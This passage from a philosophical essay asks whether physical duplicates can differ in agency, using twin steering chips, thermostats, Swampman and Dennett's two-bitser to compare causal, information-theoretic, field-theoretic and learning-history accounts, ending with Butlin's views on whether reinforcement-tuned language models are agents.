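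One of the paper's authors went further in the comments under a forum post summarising it, also called *Discovering Agents*. The author suggested that a thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers, and that a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution, because the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. "Proper agents", such as humans, can instead adapt to a new environment without evolving again. On this view, neither twin is a proper agent, but the trained chip has inherited agency and the chance chip doesn't. Inherited agency would then be a relational property, like being a genuine El Greco, and whether it is enough for agency depends on whether a history of learning can make something an agent.

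A commenter on the same post objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a system joined to its creation process is a strange object. It is strange, but Biehl's patterns also extend over time, so the objection doesn't seem decisive.

A more serious problem is deciding where the creation process begins and ends. If a plumber picked the rock out of a pile because it fitted the pipe, the plumber would have picked a different rock for a wider pipe, so the rock together with its "creation process" counts as an agent. The chance chip raises a similar problem, because someone found it and bolted it to a cart. If that person kept the chip only because it suited the corridor, the chip and its finder would together adapt to changes in the corridor. To get the verdict in the table, we have to add that the finder never checked whether the chip suited the corridor.

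Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs that it updates correctly on new evidence, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. Whether such an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on its environment or how it was created, so the test must give the same result for both twins.

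### One model, two answers

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object to the mechanism variables themselves. MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both this paper and the earlier one. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, moves towards it or away from it, and so gets it or doesn't. If we describe this with three ordinary variables, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent, because there are no mechanisms for arrows to connect. If we add mechanism variables, it finds one. MacDermott and colleagues say that these are essentially the same causal model, and that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism.

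Kenton and colleagues give a partial answer in an appendix. They consider a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what it picked and received in the first. If we leave the events of the first round out of the model, an arrow remains from the rule that sets the rewards to the program's policy. A mechanism is then whatever stays constant during a round but can change between rounds. This makes the division less arbitrary for systems that do the same thing many times. It works less well for people, who can change their policy in response to a single event, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out.

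Whether the twins appear to adapt their policy depends on what we label a mechanism and what we label a policy. Their rule never changes, but the direction they steer in changes with the location of the charging point, because the lamp changes with it. Suppose we leave the lamp out of the model, treat the location of the charging point as a mechanism, and treat "steer right" and "steer left" as two policies. Each chip then appears to adapt its policy when we move the charging point and the lamp changes with it.

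But the chips still fail step 4 of Algorithm 1. If we disconnect the steering from the wheels, each chip keeps switching direction whenever the lamp changes, whereas an agent that knew its steering had no effect would have no reason to. So relabelling the variables can change which arrows we draw for the twins, but here it doesn't make them agents.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which doesn't need mechanism variables. On this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal.

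To calculate the score, we first choose a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Systems can pursue a goal well or badly, so for every average utility that is possible, we find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of model policies, from the best possible to the worst, that assume nothing beyond how well the system does. We then pick the model that best predicts what the system actually does, and compare it with guessing at random:

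MEG(π) = max E_π [ log π_model(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, n is the number of available actions, and the maximum is over the model policies. For a sequence of decisions, the terms are added up.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model predicts this with probability 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal that the system can't affect.

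When a system's goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that gives the highest score. They tested both versions of the measure in a simulated grid where a program has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. When they made the program choose its moves at random more often, both scores fell towards zero.

Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal grew to three squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. Searching for the best-fitting goal instead gave scores between 32 and 36, because the program always headed for the nearest squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

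Both twins score 0.69 for reaching the charging point, the highest score possible on the measure, because each goes there every time. Yet neither chip is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition. The results differ because MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts what a system does, while Kenton and colleagues' definition also depends on what the system would do if the world changed.

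This brings back the problem of the rock. Suppose we treat the rock's size as its "action", with ten possible sizes of which only one blocks the pipe. The rock then gets the maximum score for ten options, ln 10 or about 2.3, even though its size is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that they interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and evidence can mislead. The chance chip's score would then be like twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, which is strong evidence of bias even though the coin is fair.

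Rewiring the carts shows another difference between the two approaches. The twins would still score 0.69, because a chip that always steers to the wrong end is just as predictable as one that always steers to the right end. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The twins would then fall to −0.69 after the rewiring and stay there, while a chip that could still learn would climb back to 0.69. They also suggest applying their measure to systems under intervention, but leave this for future work. Doing so would bring back much of what Kenton and colleagues were testing for, without the mechanism variables, though the score would still depend on which outcomes we chose to measure.

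### Parts that never do anything

If agency depends on what a system would do, it can depend on parts of the system that never do anything. A similar problem arises in debates about free will. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt imagines that a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not intervene, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide on something else, Black would make him perform the action, perhaps by threatening him, hypnotising him or manipulating his brain. Black could predict the decision from a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he makes a certain choice. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black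 does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened.

Frankfurt's argument concerns responsibility, but some philosophers think that action itself requires alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) explains that this requirement is one way to distinguish what we do from what merely happens to us, such as blushing or waking up because of a noise. On this view, Jones doesn't act when Black is watching, which is hard to believe because he thinks and moves exactly as he would if he were alone. The view also implies that an addict who takes a drug because of an irresistible urge isn't doing anything, and that nobody ever acts if determinism is true.

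We can build a similar case in the corridor with two chips. The first has a running learning circuit that has already settled on the right rule. The second is a copy of the first, with an added guard circuit that would lock its settings as soon as they began to change. If nobody ever alters the corridor, the guard never operates, and the two chips steer the same way for as long as they last. But only the first chip would adapt if someone rewired its cart, so only the first is an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

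Someone who finds Frankfurt's example convincing may think this is the wrong result, because the guard plays no part in anything the chip does. But some properties do depend on idle parts. A house with a working smoke alarm is safer than one without, even if neither ever catches fire. The guard can matter if agency is like safety in this way, but not if agency depends only on what actually produces the system's behaviour. In that case, Kenton and colleagues' definition uses the wrong criterion.

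A common reply to Frankfurt is that Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will decide. Jones could have given a different sign, so he still has a small alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. The guarded chip also has a small alternative, because its settings have to start changing before the guard can lock them. But this is a very limited kind of adaptation, since the chip's rule for steering would never change.

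Whatever we decide about the guard, the two chips are not physical duplicates, because the guard's atoms are part of the chip's microstate even if the guard never operates. The two chips are therefore not a counterexample to local supervenience, and neither are the lookup table and the chip it copies.

Frankfurt's own case is different because Black is outside Jones. A Jones whom Black is watching and a Jones who is alone could match atom for atom until Black stepped in. Whether they have the same abilities depends on what we hold fixed when we ask what they could have done. If we hold fixed only what is inside Jones, both could have done otherwise. If we also hold Black fixed, only the Jones who is alone could have, so the duplicates differ in ability because of their surroundings.

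## Agency as a matter of surroundings

Jones and his unwatched duplicate have different options, but each decides what to do and does it. Surroundings would matter more for agency if they determined what a system's goal was or whether it had one.

### The same machine in two countries

In 1987 Daniel Dennett described a device whose function depends on where it is. The "two-bitser" ("two bits" is old slang for a quarter) is the coin-slot mechanism of an American drinks machine. A US quarter puts it into a physical state, Q, that amounts to "this is a US quarter", and the machine accepts the coin. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, wrongly.

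Suppose a drinks company in Panama installs the mechanism to detect quarter-balboas. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard machine can't distinguish them.

| Object in the slot | State of the mechanism | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Mistake | Correct |
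| Worthless disc | Q | Mistake | Mistake |

The move changes what Q is about, and therefore which responses are mistakes. It doesn't change the mechanism's parts, the laws they follow, or its response to any particular piece of metal. According to Dennett, whether the mechanism is a quarter detector or a balboa detector depends on what its builders, owners and users want it for, not on anything inside it.

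The idea that content depends on surroundings comes from a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in the 1970s. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is not H₂O but another compound that looks and tastes the same. When a woman on Earth and her duplicate on Twin Earth say "water", they are talking about different liquids, even though nothing in their heads differs. (Strictly speaking, they can't be duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Dennett's example avoids this problem because the coins aren't part of the mechanism.)

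Neither example yet shows a difference in agency. If both women are thirsty and reach for a glass, only one of them is reaching for H₂O, but they are equally agents. The mechanism likewise sorts coins in both countries. In both cases, the surroundings affect only which goal a system has.

A device's surroundings would affect whether it is an agent at all if some surroundings gave it no goal. Dennett also considers a two-bitser that arrives in Panama by accident, before anyone there has a use for it, and says that its state would mean nothing when it first accepted a balboa. If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and a device gets its goals from its users, then a device without users can't be an agent, whatever is inside it.

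Jerry Fodor thought such machines were irrelevant to minds. On his view, a machine's meaning is borrowed from us, while our thoughts have meaning in their own right. Dennett replies that natural selection designed us much as engineers design machines, so our meanings are borrowed too. If Fodor is right, changing an agent's surroundings can't remove all its goals in this way. But the twin controllers could still lose all their goals this way, because any goal they have is plausibly borrowed.

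The engineers want the trained chip to reach the charging point. If the person who bolted the chance chip to its cart wants the same for that chip, both chips have the same borrowed goal, even though nobody designed the chance chip. If that person had used it as a paperweight instead, it would not have had that goal.

### Information that helps a system survive

We might avoid relying on users by choosing a goal that a system can have without them, such as continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure how much of the information a system has about its environment serves that goal. They call any statistical correlation between the system and its environment "syntactic information", and the part the system needs to keep existing "semantic information".

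To calculate it, we first divide the world into a system X and an environment Y. We also choose a length of time τ and the probabilities of the different starting states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then define the system's viability as the negative of its entropy at the end:

V = −H(X_τ)

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over possible states. Living things have to keep it low because very few arrangements of their atoms are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite one estimate that in the bacterium *E. coli*, all possible arrangements outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, though. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low while turning into something else.

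The next step is to scramble the correlation between system and environment. We keep the same mixture of systems and the same mixture of environments, but pair them at random and let events run as before. The value of the information is the viability this costs:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over a year, so their information about their surroundings has very little value. A hurricane is also about as likely to survive the next hour if we move it to another stretch of warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to die if we move it to a randomly chosen forest, because it no longer knows where to look for food.

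Full scrambling doesn't tell us which information mattered. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble it partially, using a function φ that lumps some states of the environment together. The system keeps its information about which lump it is in, but not about differences within a lump. The amount of semantic information is the least that we can keep without changing viability:

S = min over φ of I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), with V unchanged

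Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the system's starting state carries about the environment. In the simulation, a creature starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. Its accurate record of where the food is carries log₂5, or 2.32 bits. The creature can eat when it is within one location of the food, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle locations, where it can eat immediately. Treating these three as one leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information.

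A simpler creature shows how the result depends on the environment. Suppose it starts in the middle of a row and has a single setting, "left" or "right", that determines which way it walks. In a sparse field, the food is equally likely to be at either end of the row, and the setting always points toward it. In a rich field, the setting also points toward the food, but the food is always just beside the middle, on one side or the other. In a misleading field, the food is at one of the ends, but the wind carries its smell the wrong way, so the setting always points away from it. Suppose also that all survivors end up in the same state, while a dead creature is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, which is 10 bits of entropy.

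| Field | Final entropy | Final entropy after scrambling | Value of the information | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| Rich | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Misleading | 10 bits | 6 bits | −4 bits | 1 bit |

In the sparse field, scrambling makes the setting wrong half the time, so half the creatures starve. The entropy is then 1 bit for whether the creature is alive, plus half of 10 bits for its state if it is dead. In the rich field, scrambling makes no difference because the creature eats wherever its setting points. In the misleading field, scrambling helps because a random setting is better than one that is always wrong.

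A creature with the setting "left" could be the same, atom for atom, in all three fields. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the higher a system scores for semantic information, the more of an autonomous agent it is. If so, duplicates can differ in how much agency they have. The difference would come from their surroundings rather than their origins, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert set out to define semantic information without referring to a system's past.

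They leave open which of their measures is best for finding agents. The creature that always walks away from its food is as much of an agent as the one that always finds it if we use the amount of semantic information, but less of an agent than a rock if we use the value of that information. Both measures rank the creature in the rich field the same as an ideal rock, which is odd, because the creature would find food if we moved it to the sparse field with a correct setting. The results also depend on the period, the starting probabilities and where we draw the line between system and environment.

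The twin chips get the same score in matching corridors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second version of the measure covers information that a system picks up while running, such as the chips' readings of the lamp. Scrambling these readings would send each cart to the wrong end half the time, and its battery could go flat. A flat battery doesn't disturb a chip's silicon, so each chip on its own scores close to zero. The score can be higher if we count the cart and battery as part of the system. If we then add a second charging point at the other end of one corridor, the cart there no longer needs the lamp and its score falls, though its chip is still identical to the other.

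### Guidance from outside, control from inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also give surroundings a large role, but they distinguish being goal-directed from being an agent. On their field theory, something is goal-directed when a larger field surrounds and directs it. Goal-directed things show persistence, returning to their course after a disturbance, and plasticity, finding that course from different starting points.

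A dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung has to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. The beetle keeps to its course over stones and through grass by following polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's brain is necessary for this behaviour but can't direct it alone, because only the light carries the information about which way to go.

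By this standard, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. Babcock and McShea don't consider it an agent to any significant degree, because agency requires the directing field and the thing it directs to be inside the same system. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a current and the other swimming out to escape noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second is the work of an agent, because brain states such as wanting quiet control the swimmer's muscles. Agency comes in degrees, and systems with more levels of internal control generally have more of it.

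Babcock and McShea discuss a bacterium that alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. In a food gradient, its runs get longer as the food gets more concentrated, so it tends to move towards the food. Without a gradient, it still runs and tumbles, but not towards anywhere in particular. Babcock and McShea say it has *more* agency without the gradient, because nothing outside it is directing where it goes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure suggests it has less, because without a gradient it has no information about which direction leads to food. On both theories, identical bacteria can differ in agency because of their surroundings.

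They also disagree about hurricanes. Babcock and McShea count a hurricane as an agent to some degree because its rotating air directs the eye and the wall around it, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert find that the hurricane's information has little value.

Babcock and McShea's verdict on the bacterium has a problem. They say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. The chemistry inside the bacterium still controls its tail when there is a gradient, so the amount of internal control needn't fall. Only its share of the total control falls, because the gradient now has some too. Measuring agency by that share leads to strange results, such as a beetle with its eyes covered having more agency than one that can see the sky.

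Babcock and McShea accept this result. They say organisms do best when they give up some agency to their environment, and that a bacterium with complete control of itself will eventually starve. Their position is consistent, but it changes what "agency" means. The covered beetle is worse at getting away from the dung pile, so it has less agency on the definition used here.

According to field theory, the twins have the same small degree of agency because they have the same internal levels of control and the same lamp directing them from outside.

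### A thermostat without its heater

Two identical wireless thermostats hang in rooms that are identical except that the heater in the second room is unplugged. Each thermostat sends an "on" signal when its room is below 20 degrees and an "off" signal otherwise. Both rooms are at 17 degrees, so both thermostats are sending "on", but only the first room is about to get warmer.

If the first thermostat always sends the better signal, it scores 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness toward keeping its room near 20 degrees. The second scores 0 because no signal it sends can affect the temperature.

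Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives both thermostats a score close to zero, because neither needs a warm room to stay intact. But if the rooms were in a polar hut where frost would destroy the electronics, the first thermostat would need its information about the temperature to stay intact, while the same information would not help the second.

According to field theory, unplugging the heater doesn't reduce the thermostat's internal control, because its sensor still controls its transmitter. But the second room's temperature is no longer goal-directed towards 20 degrees. The first room's temperature returns to 20 after someone opens a window on a cold day and reaches 20 from many colder starting points, while the second room's does neither.

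### Having agency and exercising it

It is hard to believe that unplugging a heater across the room could turn an agent into a non-agent. One can reply that the second thermostat still has all its capacities and has lost only the conditions it needs to exercise them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a similar distinction with a tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court without a racquet, she still has the general ability, because she has the training and has served many times before.

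The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend on what an agent is like inside, and wide abilities, which also depend on the agent's surroundings. Two intrinsic duplicates under the same laws must have the same narrow abilities but can have different wide ones. The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, so we should probably speak of a thermostat's capacities, but the same distinction applies. The two thermostats have the same narrow capacities, but only the first has the wide capacity to warm its room.

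Vetter writes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that abilities are in many ways central to what it means to be an agent, and that we exercise them when we act. This suggests that an agent is something that has certain capacities, and that it acts by exercising them. A swimmer in a strong current is still an agent even though she can't get back to the beach. Likewise, the creature in the rich field, unlike a rock, has the capacity to find distant food, even though it doesn't need to at the moment.

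Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a change that would move their measure in this direction. We could use whichever starting probabilities make a system's information most valuable, instead of taking them from the environment the system happens to be in. The creature would then get the same score in the sparse and rich fields, if we treat the fields as different starting probabilities for the same row of locations.

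This reply works only if the relevant capacities are intrinsic, and philosophers disagree about whether all capacities are. Jennifer McKitrick argues in *The metaphysics of dispositions* that some are extrinsic, meaning that a perfect duplicate might lack them. Her examples include vulnerability. A town behind a flood wall, for instance, is less vulnerable than an identical town without one. Seungbae Park disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. He proposes that an object has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way. The second thermostat meets this definition, because it would turn on a heater if a working one were within range.

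We can accept that some capacities depend on a system's surroundings without accepting that agency does. A prisoner tied to a chair can control almost nothing, but nobody concludes that the prisoner isn't an agent. If agency requires only narrow capacities, which depend solely on a system's internal makeup, then moving one twin to a completely different corridor could change what it achieves but not whether it is an agent.

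We still have to specify the conditions when we describe a capacity. If we link the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, its "on" signal makes a cold room colder. Nothing inside the thermostat determines whether that signal warms or cools the room, so it has the capacity to keep a room at 20 degrees only relative to heaters. Similarly, the two-bitser has the capacity to detect quarters only relative to places where quarters are the coins that matter.

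One way to deal with this is to consider how a system would do in many surroundings. Simon Kittle distinguishes global abilities, which an agent could exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which work only in a narrow range. The thermostat's capacity is very local. A chip that could relearn its task after someone rewired its cart would have a more global one, and a person who noticed that the room was getting colder could turn the air conditioner off. We could therefore say that a system is more of an agent if it would reach the same goal in a wider range of surroundings. Physical duplicates would then need to have the same degree of agency, provided we judged them against the same range.

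To say what a simple device's goal is, though, we would still need a reason to choose heaters over air conditioners, or quarters over balboas. The most obvious reason is that someone built or chose the device for one rather than the other, which is a fact about its past.

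## Agency as a matter of history

A device's past includes what its builders wanted from it and, if it can learn, what it tried and how that turned out. Several philosophers think that a history of learning can give a system goals of its own, and that a system without such a history isn't an agent. If they are right, two physically identical systems can differ in agency.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, without anyone noticing anything wrong.

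Davidson argued that Swampman doesn't really recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He also doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it in a setting that could give it meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts at all. This goes further than Twin Earth, where both women have thoughts and differ only in which liquid they are thinking about.

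Davidson's case was about thoughts, but it extends to agency if we add the standard theory of action, which he accepted. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An agent must be able to act intentionally.
2. Intentional action is behaviour that beliefs and desires cause.
3. Beliefs and desires require a history of dealings with the world.
4. Swampman has no such history, so he has no beliefs or desires and isn't an agent.

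Anyone who thinks bacteria are agents will reject step 1. But step 3 is the one that separates Swampman from Davidson, and Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each gave a reason to accept something like it.

### Dretske's bird

Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that an output of type B must meet to be an action on Dretske's theory:

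1. The system has a type of internal state, R, that correlates with some feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good, so it gradually learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. According to Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird's pecking is an action.

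Learning is required so that the content of a thought can explain something. A soprano can shatter a glass by singing a word, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and volume, whatever the word means. Thoughts seem to raise the same problem. The bird's neurons make it peck because of their electrical properties, so it is unclear what difference it makes that they represent pellets.

Dretske's answer is that there are two things to explain. The electrical activity in the bird's neurons explains why it pecks now. That activity leads to pecking instead of, say, preening because in the past it went together with red pellets, and pecking then brought food. The correlation between the activity and red pellets also gives the state its content. Dretske called the event that sets off a behaviour its triggering cause, and whatever set up the connection its structuring cause. When someone presses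 a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing, but the electrician who connected the button to the bell is part of the structuring cause.

According to this theory, the trained chip acts but its twin, the chance chip, doesn't. One of the trained chip's internal states correlated with the charging point being on the right, and because of this correlation, the reward strengthened the connection between that state and steering right. The chance chip has the same state and connection, but it never learned anything.

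Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske never explained why the connection has to come from learning, since evolution or a designer could also have set it up. Butlin's first reply, which he admits is unsatisfying, is that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. Dretske's example of such a plant was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin adds that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into its original form, and a thermostat lacks that independence.

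Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a different reason. An agent must control what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own. Räz thinks a system makes a mechanism its own by learning from its successes and failures. When engineers let a program learn, they give up some control to it. This helps explain why a learning program might be more of an agent than one whose designers wrote every rule. It helps less with the chip that formed by chance, because that chip has no designer who could be in control instead.

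### Functions fixed by selection

Millikan's reason comes from biology. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) illustrates it with a heart attack. Suppose a clot blocks a man's coronary artery, and at that moment an exact double of him forms by chance. They both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with the man, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood and his is failing to pump it. But nothing is wrong with the double, because there is nothing the lump in his chest is supposed to do.

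On this account, a thing's function is whatever effect explains why things of its kind have survived. The same goes for the parts of the brain that produce thoughts. A thought can be true or false only if there is something it is supposed to represent. Swampman's brain has no history of selection, so it isn't supposed to represent anything.

Requiring a history may be too strict. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined discovering that lions had sprung into existence by a single freak accident. He thought we would still say that their organs have functions. Barandiaran and colleagues' account of self-maintenance supports his view, because the double with the blocked artery needs a working heart as much as the man does.

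The account also needs limits, since not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In another of Boorse's examples, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Nicholas Shea therefore names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback.

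Having a function isn't enough for agency. A heart can perform its function well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin asks what kind of history gives a whole system a goal, rather than just giving one of its parts a function.

### Learning from later rewards

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, AlexNet assigned a probability to every category, and an algorithm then used the correct label to adjust the network's settings. Training produced an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and leads to the output "panda", and the link between the pattern and the output formed because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

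AlexNet learned by supervised learning, which differs from reinforcement learning in two ways. The feedback in supervised learning gives the right answer, while a reward only measures how well the system did. AlexNet's answer to one picture also has no effect on which picture comes next, while a reinforcement learner's outputs help determine its later inputs, so it can improve by moving into situations where more reward is available.

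According to Butlin's "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences it, and its function is to increase a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

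The trained twin fails the second condition. Its cart starts one cell from either end, so a single move finishes the run, and that move has no effect on what the lamp does in the next run. Butlin says that, for much the same reason, systems for "bandit" problems, in which a learner only has to find out which option gives the most reward, are generally not agents. So on his view, neither of the original twins is an agent.

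We can fix this by giving the chip a longer task. Suppose the corridor has four cells in a row, and a sensor sends the cart's current position to the chip. The cart starts in cell 2. A weak charger in cell 1 gives a reward of 2, a strong charger in cell 4 gives a reward of 10, and reaching either one ends the run. Moving right from cell 2 gives no immediate reward, but the strong charger is then only one move away.

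The chip learns by a method called Q-learning. For each action *a* in each state *s*, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After each move it calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the chip has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If the error is positive, the move turned out better than the chip's estimate, so the chip raises that estimate.

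Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and the chip adds half of each error to the old estimate. When a run ends, there is no next action, so the middle term is zero.

| Run | Moves | Left from cell 2 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right, right | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Right, right | 1 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Right, right | 1 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
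| After many runs | All moves tried often | 2 | 9 | 10 |

In run 2, the chip reaches the strong charger but learns only that moving right from cell 3 is good. In run 3, moving right from cell 2 earns no reward itself, but it takes the chip to cell 3, which the chip now values at 5 because of the strong charger. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for moving right from cell 2 rises to 2.25, which is more than the true value of moving left.

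The finished chip moves right from cell 2 because doing so led to later rewards during training. This is what Butlin means by sensitivity to instrumental value. Butlin's own example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games this way from the screen's pixels and the score.

Other learning methods also qualify, such as Monte Carlo control, which records how much reward followed each action over whole runs but not which state each action led to. But a program that works out the best route from a map its programmer supplied isn't an agent on Butlin's view, because it doesn't learn. This result is awkward because such a planner could find a new route whenever someone gave it a new map, which seems at least as much like agency as always moving right.

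### Frozen, imitated and copied agents

Suppose the engineers now freeze the four-cell chip. Kagan and colleagues would say it can't be an agent, because its rule no longer changes. Butlin disagrees. He thinks an agent is something that performs actions, and that whether an output is an action depends on what caused it. The frozen chip still moves right because of what it learned, so on his view it is still an agent. It wasn't one before training, when it moved at random, but became one gradually as learning came to explain more of its behaviour.

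Butlin also considers a mimic, a system trained by supervised learning to copy what a reinforcement learner does. Someone shows it the correct move for each state and corrects its mistakes, and it never has to find out where a move leads. Butlin says the mimic isn't an agent, because its own learning process wasn't sensitive to instrumental value. Instrumental value only helps explain where its training examples came from.

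The mimic is a more realistic test than Swampman. If engineers trained a second chip to reproduce all of the first chip's estimates, 2, 9, 10 and the rest, the two chips could finish in exactly the same state without any freak accident. The theories then give these verdicts:

| How the chip got its settings | Dretske | Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, one move per run (the trained twin) | Acts | Not an agent |
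| Reward, several moves per run | Acts | Agent |
| Supervised learning from correct answers | Acts | Not an agent |
| Chance | Doesn't act | Not an agent at first |

Engineers can save a network's settings, or weights, in a file and load them into any number of machines. Butlin's claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, so each machine is a separate candidate for agency. At one point he requires that "the system has undergone a process which includes learning". Taken literally, this excludes every machine that received its weights from a file, including most of those people use.

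More plausibly, the copy inherits its history. A person's heart has a function because it descends from hearts that went through natural selection, even though it didn't go through selection itself. A loaded file descends from the training in a similar way, because different training would have produced a different file. The chance chip doesn't descend from any training, which is why it also failed when Kenton and colleagues' test included the creation process.

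But if copies inherit agency, the mimic seemingly should too, because training one chip to reproduce another chip's estimates exactly is a slow way of copying them. Butlin could reply that the mimic went through its own learning process, of the wrong kind, while loading a file involves no new learning. It would be strange, though, if learning its settings this way kept a chip from being an agent when loading the same settings would have made it one.

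### Language models after reinforcement learning

In 2022 Butlin concluded that large language models aren't agents if they have only learned to predict the next word of a text. During this training, a model's guess has no effect on which words come next, so the model can't learn to choose one word for the sake of what it makes possible later. The way people use these models hides this, because they add each new word to the input and run the model again. Butlin mentioned that developers had begun to improve some models by reinforcement learning, but he didn't separately judge whether those models were agents.

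Butlin returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents", which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists as forthcoming in the journal *Inquiry*. Language agents combine a language model with additions such as a memory. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on the debate, Butlin now says that an agent must be able to produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. He treats basic chatbots as borderline, because they may learn systematically enough within a conversation. He counts chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback as agents, with the reservation that their training rewards replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations.

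Butlin also counts the "generative agents" of Park and colleagues (2023), 25 simulated characters in a virtual town. A program gives the language model each character's goals and memories, prompts it for the character's next action, and stores what happens. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve.

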